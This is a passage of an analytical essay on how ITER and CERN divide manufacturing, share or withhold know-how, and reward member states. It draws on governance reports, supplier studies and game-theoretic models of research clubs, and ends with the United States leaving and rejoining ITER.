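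*A Star in a Bottle* (Khatchadourian, 2014) followed Stefano Chiocchio, the engineer responsible for making ITER's parts fit together. Chiocchio blamed politics for many of the design conflicts. Each Domestic Agency had competed for the most advanced components so that its industry could gain the know-how, and the work was divided in ways that made little engineering sense. Khatchadourian concluded that a single manufacturer should have built the whole vessel. In one dispute, the design called for welds but the Europeans chose bolts, which were cheaper, and Chiocchio's team could do little except try to persuade them to change their minds. One would expect this choice under a system of fixed credits, since Europe kept the savings and others might have to deal with any problems the change caused.

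Splitting production of the vessel among countries was riskier than splitting production of the wire. ITER could test each batch of wire and reject the bad ones, and a cable that passed would work regardless of who had made it. But a vessel sector can meet most of its specification and still cause problems if its edges don't match the next sector's. The negotiators anticipated this problem, and for certain shared components that mattered for safety, they wanted either a consortium or one lead firm with the others working under it.

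The benefits of making vessel sectors are also harder to measure than those of making wire. A wire maker processes hundreds of billets, and its yields show whether it is improving. A firm that makes only two vessel sectors has little chance to improve, though it would still learn a great deal about welding thick steel to fine tolerances. For a country that wants to build its own fusion plants, that knowledge may be worth more than experience with wire, because it could buy wire from abroad.

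### What European industry gained

The best public figures on European industry come from the Commission's 2017 report. Between 2008 and 2015, Europe awarded about €3.6 billion for ITER through some 750 contracts and 150 grants, benefiting companies from at least 20 EU countries. The Commission concluded that ITER had brought Europe new knowledge, advanced technology and skilled jobs.

These figures only weakly support that conclusion. They show what Europe spent, but a firm can earn a great deal by pouring concrete without learning anything new. The Commission also made no comparison with what the same firms would have done without ITER, or with what other research spending would have achieved. It was hardly neutral either, since it represents Europe on the ITER Council and the report accompanied its proposals for Europe's future contribution.

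Some of the members' spending built know-how in other countries' firms. Europe bought some of its wire from Oxford Superconducting Technology in New Jersey. *New Jersey firm creates jobs and vital components for world leading experiment*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, gives the value of the European contract as $47.3 million, against $11.6 million for the firm's order from the American agency. The firm's output of this kind of wire grew from a few tonnes a year to 30. So European taxpayers paid for most of the American factory's expansion. This was probably good for ITER, which needed the wire quickly, but it means a member's spending is a poor guide to how much its own industry learned.

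### Interfaces, delay and weak authority

Dividing the work created many handovers. Norbert Holtkamp, then ITER's deputy head, counted 11,000 activities that the central organisation and the agencies had to synchronise, according to Physics Today's *ITER collaboration defuses standoff*. For the central solenoid, for example, Japan supplied the cable, an American factory wound it into six modules, and the crew in France stacks them. Each module took more than two years to make, according to NucNet, so a problem with the cable could delay work in both the United States and France.

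The worst early bottleneck was the building that houses the reactor. Europe had to build it, but could not finish the design until it knew the size, weight and connections of everything that would go inside. Rem Haange, ITER's technical director, told Nature that when he arrived in 2011, the other agencies had supplied none of this data (republished in Scientific American as *Nuclear Fusion Project Struggles to Put the Pieces Together*, 2012). The builders could not simply fix mistakes later, because for safety reasons nobody may drill into many of the finished walls. The engineers' solution was to set more than 80,000 steel plates into the walls to hold equipment whose position they did not yet know. Europe, which was paying for the plates, complained that there were too many.

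The central organisation could not settle such arguments by threatening to give the work to someone else. ITER describes itself and the Domestic Agencies as partners rather than client and supplier. Under this arrangement, the body responsible for the machine did not control most of the money spent on it.

The system also let the ITER Organization change a part's design while the Domestic Agency making the part usually paid for the change. By December 2015, Europe's agency estimated its overruns at more than €2 billion. The original plan had valued all of Europe's components at about €1.7 billion in 2008 prices.

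The Commission blamed these overruns largely on design changes by the ITER Organization. It had an interest in saying so, since Europe was paying, but it also criticised Europe's own agency, which had lacked industrial expertise and had had five directors in nine years. The European Court of Auditors approved the agency's accounts every year but warned that costs might keep rising. In 2016 the European Parliament delayed its approval of the agency's 2014 budget by about six months.

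The ITER Agreement requires an independent assessment of the organisation's management every two years. The 2013 assessment found poor leadership at the top, recommended replacing the Director-General early and called for simpler decision-making. The new Director-General, who took office in 2015, got authority over all technical matters and set up joint teams with the agencies for the most important components. The number of deputies fell from seven, one for each member, to two. ITER also created a reserve fund, which all the members pay into, to compensate agencies for design changes. From then on, the ITER Organization had to pay for its changes from its own budget.

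The 2015 assessment found that cooperation had improved and that the project was meeting nearly all of its construction milestones. ITER had kept in-kind procurement throughout, so much of the earlier trouble must have come from weak management and badly designed incentives. A project that splits its manufacturing among members can avoid some of ITER's problems by giving its central organisation real authority and a reserve fund from the start.

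Faulty components contributed to the delay in the 2024 schedule. Faults can arise when several members share the work on a component, but they also occur when one member is responsible for all of it. Korea alone was responsible for the thermal shield whose cooling pipes cracked. Japan alone was responsible for the central solenoid's cable, and tests in 2011 found that it would last only a tenth as long as ITER needed, according to Physics Today's *ITER solves problem with superconducting cables* (2012). Engineers fixed the cable problem by early 2012.

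Nobody can reliably say how much of ITER's delay and cost came from dividing the work. The project also started with an immature design and an estimate that many insiders thought was far too low, many of its parts were the first of their kind, and the Fukushima accident led to stricter safety requirements. A centrally run ITER would have had all of these problems too. From the evidence, I still think divided manufacture was among the main causes, because it made each of the other problems slower and more expensive to fix.

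### Would the members have joined without the work?

Defenders of the system reply that a cheaper, centrally run ITER was never a real option, because governments would not have sent billions of euros to France to pay other countries' firms.

The bargain over ITER's site suggests that Japan valued the work of building the reactor's parts a great deal. Europe and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and the dispute held up the project until 2005. Japan gave way in return for several concessions, including Europe's agreement to transfer work worth about a tenth of the construction cost to Japanese suppliers. As a result, Japan got roughly twice as much of the manufacturing as China or Korea while paying the same share. However, Japan might have valued the contracts and jobs as much as the know-how.

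China also pushed for advanced work. According to Khatchadourian, when European engineers proposed to build the reactor's inner wall, a Chinese official angrily called it arrogant to assume China couldn't make one. China got part of the wall. National pride seems to have mattered as well as industrial policy.

Robinson (2019), in *Science Mega-Project Communities*, similarly argues from more than 70 interviews with people connected to ITER, CERN and the International Space Station that well-designed funding systems allow governments to commit to such projects and keep up support for them at home. His interviewees mostly belonged to projects that had survived, and could not say for certain what their governments would have done under a different system. The OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023) also recommends flexible in-kind contributions to bring in more countries. It advises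 partners to be open from the start about the industrial return they expect, meaning the value of the contracts their firms win relative to the partners' own contributions.

This is a good argument for giving every member some demanding work, but a weaker one for dividing a single component among several members. India joined without making any of the magnets, and the United States alone makes the central solenoid's modules. The members could have offered Korea another complete component in place of its vessel sectors, though Korea might have objected if it most wanted to learn to build the vessel.

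## What does CERN give to everyone, and what does it keep for its members?

CERN gives its scientific results to everyone, including governments that have not joined. It reserves for members a vote on how to run the laboratory, most of the staff jobs, and the right to bid for most of its contracts. Suppliers seem to gain a good deal of know-how from the more demanding contracts.

### Why the founders wanted publication

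Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It rules out work for military requirements and requires that CERN's results be "published or otherwise made generally available". The ITER Agreement provides only for "appropriate" dissemination, but CERN's Convention has no such qualification and makes no exception for results that might be worth money.

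CERN's founders wrote its convention eight years after Hiroshima. Governments had treated nuclear physics as a military secret during the war, and the public knew it had led to the atomic bomb. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces both the convention's ban on military work and its requirement to publish to that awareness. People could more easily believe that a laboratory with "nuclear" in its name was not working on weapons if they could read everything it found.

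Openness probably also made it easier to recruit member states. The twelve founding states included West Germany, which several of the others had recently fought, and communist Yugoslavia. Few governments would have shared nuclear secrets with either, but they had less to worry about in a laboratory that had no secrets. The founders also hoped to stop European physicists from leaving for the United States. Physicists build their careers on publications, so a secretive laboratory would have had trouble keeping them.

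The duty binds CERN, but a member state may withhold any of its own information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. The duty covers "experimental and theoretical work", which clearly includes measuring a particle's mass but less clearly includes engineering the magnets that steered the beam. CERN has separate, less open policies for its technology.

### Papers, data and the Web

For its first few decades, CERN published its research in printed scientific journals, which people could read only with a subscription or a good library. CERN now leads SCOAP3, a partnership of libraries and research funders that pays journals to make particle physics papers free for anyone to read.

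CERN releases data more slowly. Each large experiment at its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is built and run by a collaboration of universities and institutes from many countries. Under the open data policy that CERN and the main LHC collaborations adopted in 2020, a collaboration starts to release its processed data about five years after collecting them, and aims to release the full set by the time the experiment closes. The raw data stay private because outsiders would struggle to interpret them.

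For those five years the data are a club good for the collaboration, not for CERN's member states. An American university that helped build a detector can use the data at once, while a German university that did not take part has to wait, even though Germany is a member. The head start therefore gives institutes a reason to join an experiment, but it gives governments no reason to join CERN.

The most famous thing CERN has given away is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there in 1989. On 30 April 1993, CERN put the Web's basic software, including the programs for reading and serving pages, into the public domain. It gave up all its intellectual property rights in that software, so anyone could use, change or sell it without asking. CERN said it wanted to encourage common standards in networking. Its member states, which had paid for the work, got the same rights to the software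 as everyone else.

The Convention did not strictly require CERN to give the Web away, since CERN could have published a full description of it and still charged for licences. CERN Courier argues that forty years of publishing had made openness a habit at the laboratory. It also claims that CERN would make the same choice again, even knowing how important the Web would become, this time with a modern open-source licence. The second claim is open to doubt, but the habit does seem real. CERN has since written an open licence for hardware designs, so that other laboratories and firms can build its electronics.

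### Patents and licences

Many inventions in CERN's accelerators and detectors have uses outside particle physics, and the member states want their own industry to profit from them. CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) explains how CERN tries to reconcile this aim with openness.

CERN staff who develop a promising technology should report it before they make it public. CERN's specialists then have up to four weeks to tell the inventor whether CERN will seek a patent. They consider one only if the invention has commercial potential and a patent would help CERN pass it on or make it more attractive to companies. Until CERN files the application, it discusses the invention only under non-disclosure agreements, because early publication could destroy the right to a patent. It also uses these agreements to protect some know-how, mainly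 in research and consultancy for paying clients. Few of the secrets CERN keeps concern physics.

CERN normally keeps ownership of what it invents and licenses it to others. It asks for a fair share of the revenue from commercial licences, while universities usually pay less. When earning money from a technology would get in the way of spreading it, CERN puts spreading it first. A company can get an exclusive licence if it has to invest heavily to bring a product to market, but it keeps the exclusivity only if it does so. For software, CERN favours open source.

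CERN's policy gives "preference" to industry in its member states. CERN also regularly tells a forum of their representatives about new technologies, so their companies may hear of an opportunity first. But the policy gives them no reserved period, no discount and no right to a licence. An ITER member has a much firmer claim, since it can demand free research licences for other members' inventions. CERN's preference helps a company only if other companies want the same technology, and it makes no difference for open-source software, which anyone can use.

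CERN also refuses to transfer technology for military uses. It can enforce this when it grants licences, but it cannot stop militaries from reading its papers.

### Using CERN without joining

The United States has never been a member of CERN, yet more of the visiting scientists who work on experiments there, known as users, come from American institutes than from those of any member state. At the end of 2024, 2,101 users came from American institutes, according to CERN (2025). Italy, the largest source among the members, had 1,657 and France had 856. At least 4,100 users came from countries that were neither members nor associate members.

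The funding agencies of all participating states, members or not, help pay for the experiments they work on, and CERN covers only part of the cost. *Technology Transfer and Technological Learning through CERN's procurement activity* (Bianchi-Streit, 2004) put the budget for the LHC's detectors at about 1.5 billion Swiss francs, of which CERN paid a fifth. The accelerator cost about twice as much, and most of that money came from the members. American physicists could therefore search for the Higgs boson without their government paying a member's annual contribution. The members presumably accept this because the experiments need the non-members' money and people.

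CERN can exclude outsiders from its laboratory, but they can still read its results. Russia no longer appears on CERN's list of states with cooperation agreements, yet physicists in Russia can read the same papers as physicists in Italy, a member state.

A country that left CERN would still have access to its results, because CERN publishes them. Publication may make governments more willing to support CERN, for instance because it reassures them about weapons or because they approve of basic science. But a government can want CERN to exist for these reasons and leave other countries to pay for it.

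### What full members pay and get

A full member's clearest privilege is its vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, but the Convention requires more for important ones. The annual budget needs two-thirds of the members voting. A large new research programme needs two-thirds of all the members, currently 17 of 25, and so does the choice of Director-General. Admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote. No member can block a new collider alone, but each votes on whether to build one. The United States is not a member, so American physicists have to use whichever machine the members choose.

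CERN bases contributions on national income, so Germany pays far more than Estonia, though each has one vote. A state that joins late also makes a special payment towards what earlier members have already spent on construction, and CERN uses the money to reduce those members' contributions. This rule makes sense for any project with high initial costs because it reduces the advantage of waiting until others have built the machine. The CERN Council can also vote by a two-thirds majority to expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, whereas the ITER Council has no such procedure.

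Citizens of member states can compete for all of CERN's staff posts. Member states' students and engineers can train there, and their firms can bid for its contracts without a fixed upper limit.

### The cheaper tier

Since 2010, CERN has also offered associate membership, which costs less than full membership and carries fewer benefits. Eleven countries now have it. The terms appear in Cyprus's 2025 agreement with CERN, which the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus (2026) printed when the country ratified it.

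Cyprus applied to become a full member in 2009 and became an associate in 2016 as a step towards full membership. A CERN task force visited in 2022 and found that the country met most of the criteria, but that its community of physicists needed to grow and get more funding. In 2024 Cyprus asked to become an ordinary associate instead, a status with no time limit. At the end of that year it had 12 users at CERN.

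It will pay a tenth of what a full member of its size would pay, or a minimum fee if that is higher. CERN set the minimum at one million Swiss francs in 2019 and has since adjusted it for rising costs. A larger associate may have to pay more than a tenth, depending on how many of its scientists use CERN. CERN says that states preparing for full membership have started at 25 percent or more.

In return, Cyprus can take part in the scientific and training programmes and speak at the Council's open sessions, but it cannot vote. Its citizens can take staff posts only on limited-duration contracts. In principle, the combined value of the jobs and contracts that Cypriots win may not exceed the country's contribution for the year. If the total gets close to that ceiling, CERN may stop considering Cypriot firms and job applicants until it falls.

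| | Full member | Associate member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Free | Free | Free |
| Annual contribution | Share of the budget based on national income | At least 10% of the full rate, with a minimum (CHF 1 million in 2019, adjusted since) | None, but its funding agencies pay towards experiments they join |
| Council | One vote | May attend and speak at open sessions; no vote | No vote; Japan and the United States are observers for the LHC |
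| Contracts | Firms can bid, with no ceiling | Firms can bid, up to the ceiling | Firms can bid only in exceptional cases |
| Staff posts | All kinds | Limited-duration contracts, within the same ceiling | Rarely |
| Work on experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes, through institutes that join an experiment |

As the first row of the table shows, CERN gives members and non-members the same access to knowledge. When it wanted to offer a cheaper tier of membership, it took away votes, permanent jobs and contracts, because those were the benefits it could withhold.

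The ceiling also means that an associate cannot, in principle, get back more in contracts and salaries than it pays in. The eleven governments that became associates must therefore value something besides this money, such as training, prestige or closer contact with the laboratory.

### How CERN shares out its contracts

CERN and the experiments spent 633 million Swiss francs on purchases in 2025, according to CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. Under the principles of CERN's purchasing rules, only firms in member and associate member states can generally bid (CERN, 2024). The exceptions are mostly cases where no member can make the part or where the collaborations pay. For instance, the chips for the LHC's new detectors depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

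The members also want CERN's purchases divided fairly among them. CERN measures this with a return coefficient, which is a state's share of purchases divided by its share of the budget, averaged over four years. A state that supplies 6 percent of the goods and pays 10 percent of the budget has a coefficient of 0.6. The calculation leaves out electricity and other utilities, purchases made with outside money, and goods from non-members. CERN calls a state "well balanced" for supplies if its coefficient reaches 1.0. The threshold is only 0.4 for on-site services such as cleaning and maintenance, which distant firms are less able to provide.

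CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025) gives firms from poorly balanced states a second chance at contracts worth more than 100,000 francs. Suppose a French firm offers a batch of vacuum chambers for 1 million francs, a Norwegian firm asks 1.1 million and a Dutch firm 1.15 million. France is well balanced, but Norway and the Netherlands are not. Because the Norwegian and Dutch bids are within 20 percent of the lowest, CERN offers the Norwegian firm the contract if it will match the French price. If it refuses, CERN makes the Dutch firm the same offer. The French firm wins only if both refuse.

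CERN pays the lowest price either way, but the rule may still raise its costs over time, because a French firm that expects to lose even if it makes the best offer has less reason to prepare one. CERN can also split a contract among several bidders, or invite only firms from the twelve states with the lowest coefficients if it expects enough competition among them.

Despite these rules, most members get less than their share. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 18 of the 25 full members, including Germany and the United Kingdom, as poorly balanced for supplies in the year to February 2027. The host countries, France and Switzerland, are well balanced, which suggests that being close by helps. The states cannot all do better than average, since the coefficients divide up a fixed total. CERN aims merely to keep the number of states below 0.4 to three or fewer, and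 in 2025 only Norway and Israel fell below that level.

A member state with a coefficient of 1.0 still pays more to CERN than its firms receive in orders, because CERN spends much of its budget on salaries and other things that are not purchases. To justify membership on industrial grounds alone, a government would have to believe that its firms gain more from the orders than CERN pays for them.

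### What the suppliers say they learned

Autio, Hameri and Bianchi-Streit surveyed firms that supplied CERN between 1997 and 2001. CERN had 6,806 suppliers in that period, most of them selling ordinary goods. The researchers selected the 629 that supplied advanced or non-standard products worth more than 25,000 francs. These firms accounted for 56 percent of CERN's purchases. The researchers received usable answers from 154 of them, about a quarter, covering 178 projects.

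Of the firms that replied, 44 percent reported significant technological learning and 38 percent had developed new products as a direct result of the contract, according to CERN Courier's *Can companies benefit from Big Science?* (2003). Thirteen percent had set up new research teams, and nearly all the respondents found it useful to tell other customers that they had worked for CERN. The respondents had developed 183 new products, and the researchers estimated that all 629 firms had developed about 500. That estimate is cautious for its kind, since simply scaling up the respondents' total would have given about 750.

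In the survey, the firms that learned were 14 years younger on average than the others, and their projects were longer and more research-intensive. They had dealt with CERN's staff much more often, and CERN had often changed the specification during the work. This fits earlier evidence from ITER's wire makers that know-how comes from solving problems on the job. Firms that only read CERN's papers don't get this contact with its staff.

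The results depend on firms' own judgement, however. A manager who enjoyed working with CERN was probably more likely to fill in the questionnaire, and could easily credit CERN with a product that the firm would have developed anyway. Bianchi-Streit reports no evidence of bias among the respondents, but a check for bias can compare only what the researchers know about every firm, such as its size and country, and not its enthusiasm for CERN. Even among suppliers that the researchers had chosen for their advanced products, more than half did not report significant learning.

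Older studies of CERN and the European Space Agency estimated that each franc spent on high-technology supplies brought the suppliers 3 to 3.5 francs in further sales and savings. This figure mostly counts turnover, so the gain to the country is much smaller. A firm that sells another million francs' worth of pumps has to pay for steel and wages, and its engineers might have made something else instead.

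### What happened to their accounts

Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues (2018), in *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures*, used company accounts and patent records instead of questionnaires. CERN gave them a list of its LHC orders from 1995 to 2008, which included 1,296 suppliers in 35 countries with at least one order over 10,000 francs. European firms, mostly in member states, received more than 99 percent of the money. The researchers found long enough financial records, covering 1991 to 2014, for 365 of the suppliers.

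Their method relies on the fact that firms got their first order in different years. If one firm started in 1998 and another in 2005, the second serves as a comparison for the first in the years between. In simplified form, the model is

Δy = β × CERN + controls + error

where Δy is the change in a firm's result from one year to the next, and CERN is 0 before the year of its first order and 1 from then on. The controls include the size of the firm, the economy of its country and, in most versions, any permanent feature of the firm, such as good management. The coefficient β measures how much faster the result grew once the firm had become a supplier.

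After their first order from CERN, firms invested more in intangible assets (a rough stand-in for research spending), filed more patents, sold more per employee and earned more. The researchers asked CERN's experts to grade a sample of orders on a scale from off-the-shelf goods to products at the technological frontier, then used the grades to split the firms into two groups. Only the high-tech suppliers increased their intangible assets. This supports the idea that firms learned from difficult work, since a good reference from CERN should have helped a supplier of standard pipes too.

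CERN usually lets suppliers patent what they invent under its contracts, which may explain part of the rise in patents. On this point CERN is less open than ITER, whose suppliers must license such inventions to the other members. A firm that learns something from a CERN order can keep it from competitors in other member states.

The profit estimates deserve more caution. After a firm's first order from CERN, the yearly change in its profit margin was about 0.85 percentage points higher. If that lasted for ten years, it would add more than eight points to margins that averaged under five percent. That is hard to believe when CERN typically placed orders with a firm in only two or three different years. The estimated effect on earnings, nearly €5 million a year, is also about sixteen times the median firm's total earnings. A few very large companies probably account for much of that effect.

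The comparison between the two groups is also weaker for margins. The high-tech suppliers' gain of 0.55 points was statistically significant. The other suppliers' estimated gain was larger, at 1.3 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The case for learning therefore rests mainly on the results for research spending.

The sample also leaves out Swiss firms, which made up 30 percent of the original suppliers, because they do not have to publish their accounts. More than half of the remaining firms are French.

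### Did CERN make them better, or choose better firms?

Bastianin and Del Bo (2019) studied firms that had registered as potential LHC suppliers and found that their technological features strongly affected which of them got an order from CERN. The rules on fair returns mattered too. A simple comparison of suppliers with other firms would therefore overstate how much suppliers learned from CERN, because CERN tended to choose firms that were already more capable.

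Castelnovo and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing each firm with its own past. That removes lasting differences between firms, but doesn't help if a firm bids for CERN's work when it is already expanding. A company that has hired new engineers and bought better machines is more likely to win a difficult order, and its patents and profits would probably have risen anyway. All the firms in the sample eventually became suppliers, so the study has no group of firms that bid and lost.

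CERN's rules could provide a better test. If two firms from poorly balanced states bid 19 and 21 percent above the lowest price, they are probably much alike, but only the first may get a chance to match that price. With enough such cases, researchers could compare what happened to firms on either side of the cutoff. CERN has the bids but treats them as confidential.

Later research mostly points the same way but doesn't settle the matter. Florio, Giffoni and colleagues surveyed 669 CERN suppliers and also found that their performance benefited, though the evidence again came from the firms' own accounts. Bastianin, Castelnovo and Zirulia found that working for CERN led to a lasting increase in companies' patenting. This makes it less likely that the firms just patented what they had made for CERN and then stopped, but inventive firms tend to stay inventive with or without CERN. In *Technology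 Transfer from Procurement Relationships in Big Science Contexts* (2023), Dal Molin, Scarrà and colleagues still called the empirical evidence limited.

Firms probably learn from CERN's difficult orders, but how much is quite uncertain. Outsiders can rarely bid, so this know-how is a reason to be a member. But the return coefficient is based only on the money spent, not on learning. CERN describes consultancy as a category it can spread widely among the members to balance their returns. A member whose firms win office studies and standard parts could reach a coefficient of 1.0 while its engineers learned very little.

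## Does shared know-how persuade states to join and stay?

ITER's members and CERN's suppliers learn things that outsiders do not, but governments may have joined for other reasons. In the 1990s, economists looking for ways to strengthen climate treaties worked out when, in theory, knowledge that only members get can hold a joint project together. The practical evidence is weaker. The United States left ITER and came back, the EU shut Switzerland out for five years, and Britain chose not to return after Brexit. In all three cases, officials talked more about cost, energy policy or relations with the EU than about know-how.

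### An idea from climate treaties

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Each country would therefore like to stay out of a climate treaty while the others sign, which economists call free-riding. Models of this problem usually predict that only a few countries will sign and stay.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, proposed tying a climate treaty to an agreement on joint research, a tactic economists call issue linkage. A more stable climate is a public good, so a country that left the combined treaty would still benefit from it. But the country would lose the technology from the joint research, which is a club good because the signatories can keep it to themselves. It would therefore stay if the technology was valuable enough. Scholefield, Martin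 and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that some proposals for AI treaties use the same idea, offering joint research and a share of the benefits to attract signatories.

In the model, each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then act as a single player, and every other country acts in its own interest. A treaty is profitable if each signatory does better than it would if nobody cooperated. It is stable if no signatory would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A profitable treaty can still be unstable, because a signatory may do even better by leaving.

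Suppose P is what a country gets as a member and Q is what it would get if it left while the others stayed. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, simply add the two agreements together, so a member stays if

P(climate) + P(research) ≥ Q(climate) + Q(research)

Once many countries have signed a climate treaty, a country tends to do better outside it, because leaving saves the cost of cutting emissions. A country does better inside a research agreement if outsiders learn little from the research. A treaty that combines the two keeps its members if each gains at least as much from being inside on research as it would from being outside on climate.

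The argument depends on several assumptions, which Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) state in *International Environmental Agreements*. Only one treaty is on offer, so countries that refuse it cannot form a club of their own. A country considering leaving expects the others to carry on without it. Every extra member makes the existing members better off. Little of the research leaks to countries that did not sign.

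Some of these assumptions fit ITER badly. A government that dislikes ITER's terms can pay for its own fusion programme or back private companies. It also can't be sure the other members would manage without it, because each member makes parts the machine needs.

Carraro and Siniscalco themselves doubted that extra members always help. Shared technology gives the members' firms an advantage over outsiders, but the advantage shrinks as more countries get the same technology. Once the group reaches a certain size, its members may prefer to turn away applicants. ITER's members can do this because they admit newcomers only by unanimous consent.

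Countries are more willing to join a research project that can exclude outsiders from its benefits. Carraro and Marchiori measure this exclusion on a scale from 0, where outsiders get the full benefit, to 1, where they get none. Every country wants to sign the research agreement above some threshold, and only some do below it. They say a project's position on the scale depends on whether members can patent their inventions, and on how long and how broadly the patents apply. CERN's physics results are close to 0, because anyone can read them. The know-how from making ITER's parts is probably much closer to 1, though it is hard to share even among members.

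*Luring others into climate action* offers some experimental support. In its game, players could commit money to a clean but less profitable investment before others had to choose. Sizeable groups of early investors were more likely to form when those investors kept the benefits than when the benefits spread to players who moved later. The players were not governments and did not need a parliament to approve their budgets.

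### Would members really shut anyone out?

The main objection is that the members may not want to carry out their threat to shut out a country that leaves. *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions* (Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan, 2000) models countries that get better at cutting emissions as they gain practice. In the model, access to other countries' technology always helps. Shutting out a country that leaves therefore hurts it, but that country is likely to withhold its own technology in return, which hurts the members too. The country knows that once it has left, the members would do better to keep trading technology with it.

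The threat of exclusion is more believable against a small country, because the members can do without its technology. Even then, Tol and colleagues found that the loss of technology was small compared with the gain from free-riding. They concluded that linkage helps "only a little bit", and only if exclusion follows automatically.

Carraro later tested the idea on a real dispute and reached a similar conclusion. In March 2001 the United States announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' emissions. In *Back to Kyoto*, Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) used a model of the world economy to ask whether Europe, Japan and the former Soviet Union could bring the United States back by reserving joint research for countries that accepted the limits. The result depended on β, the extra share of the world's knowledge that members of the research club obtain.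 The researchers tried six values, from 0.1 to 1.5. When β was 0.66 or more, the United States gained from accepting the offer and had no reason to leave afterward. When β was 0.33 or less, it did not gain from accepting.

The offer's weak point was the threat to shut the Americans out of joint research. With β at 1 and results running to 2050, Japan's payoff was 12.107 if the three partners excluded the Americans and 12.179 if they did research with them anyway. Europe's payoffs were 27.980 and 28.010. (Payoffs measure consumption, with later years counting for less.) These differences are under one percent, and the payoffs from exclusion rise and fall as β increases for no obvious economic reason, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The reasoning behind them is more convincing. A threat of exclusion is least believable against the country with the most know-how to share. The United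 States did so much research that its partners had more to lose from a split than it did, and they valued its technology more than its emission cuts.

ITER partly avoids this problem because its treaty makes exclusion the default, so nobody has to make a new decision to punish a country for staying out. This advance commitment probably matters. In the theory presented in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), which concerns trade rather than research, countries that decide separately whether to link two issues can at best hope to coordinate, and they may well fail.

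This mechanism also has less to achieve at ITER than it would in a climate treaty, because research is the whole project and members don't have to accept emission limits in return for it. Buchner and colleagues found that a club devoted only to research was profitable and stable once β reached 0.2, a much lower value than the combined treaty required. However, their model doesn't include a reactor or the cost of building one.

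### A simple rule for joining

A short formula makes the trade-off easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A state joins if

K(m − n) + B > C

K is the value of all the project's know-how to that state. The state would get a share m of the know-how as a member and a share n as an outsider. B is the value of everything else membership brings, such as contracts, prestige and influence, and C is the cost of membership. Suppose K = 10, B = 3 and C = 8.

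| Arrangement | m | n | K(m − n) | K(m − n) + B | Compared with a cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 too little |
| Sharing among members | 0.9 | 0.2 | 7 | 10 | 2 to spare |
| Need-to-know secrecy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 3 too little |

The state joins only under sharing among members. It then gets nearly all the know-how, though firms hold back some trade secrets, and outsiders learn a little from papers and former employees. Need-to-know secrecy lowers the value of membership by 5, because withholding more from outsiders adds 1 but withholding know-how from the member itself subtracts 6. To get the state to join under secrecy, the project would have to offer other rewards worth more than 3 or cut the price of membership by more than 3.

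CERN has 25 members, although with these numbers no state would join a project that publishes everything. One explanation is that B is large at CERN, where members get votes, jobs and contracts. Another is that the rule assumes the project will go ahead whether or not this state joins. A government that expects the project to collapse without it would get no know-how by staying out. Under open publication, it would join because the gain of 10 + 3 = 13 exceeds the cost of 8. Germany might believe that its contribution is decisive, but a small country rarely can.

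The values also differ between countries. Know-how is worth little to a state with no industry that could use it. A state that already leads the field may give away more than it learns, which counts as part of C. The Kyoto model produced a roughly similar result, with the United States the hardest country to satisfy.

Deciding whether to stay differs from deciding whether to join, because only future costs and benefits count. A member that leaves ITER keeps its existing licences but still owes its share of the construction cost, so it saves less money and loses less know-how than the simple rule implies.

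### The United States leaves and returns

The United States was one of ITER's original partners. In 1998, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to withdraw, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The concerns were the project's projected cost and its management, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003). The prospect of shared know-how evidently did not outweigh them. The country also had little to lose by leaving, since ITER was still only a design.

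The remaining partners then scaled the machine back, cutting its projected cost from the 1998 estimate of $10 billion to $5 billion, which the Bush administration considered reasonable. Physics Today's *US plans to rejoin ITER collaboration* reports that the United States expected to pay about a tenth of the construction cost, or $500 million.

On 30 January 2003, President Bush announced that the United States would join the negotiations to build ITER. In *Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration*, Bush (2003) said ITER's results would help produce clean, commercially available fusion energy by mid-century. He expected commercial fusion to improve energy security and reduce pollution. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2003) had a heading about promoting energy independence. Officials did not entirely agree on the purpose. According to Physics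 Today, Raymond Orbach, who ran the Energy Department's science office, thought fusion was critical to dealing with global warming, whereas the White House tied the decision to its hydrogen-car programme.

All these reasons involve knowledge, since nobody can build a fusion power plant without it. But the officials were talking about whether fusion would work, and ITER's treaty now requires it to publish its scientific results. A country that wanted only those results could read them without contributing its $500 million. Bush did not say that American firms would learn to make things that firms elsewhere could not.

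Five members of the House Science Committee came closer to that argument two days before the announcement, when they urged the government to take part in the "design, construction and operation" of the machine, according to AIP's *Representatives Press for U.S. Participation in ITER* (2003). Taking part in construction would bring both know-how and contracts, and a politician could want either.

The government's treatment of its own fusion research may also be a sign that it valued ITER's shared know-how. On the day of the announcement, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham promised researchers at Princeton that joining ITER "in no way means a lesser role" for American programmes, according to Fusion Power Associates' *Voices From the Past* (2012). Yet while the partners were still arguing over ITER's site, his department was preparing to cancel a six-year-old national fusion project, according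 to *US to pin its nuclear fusion hopes on ITER*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. The department may have expected to learn from ITER what it would otherwise have paid to find out at home, or it may just have been short of money.

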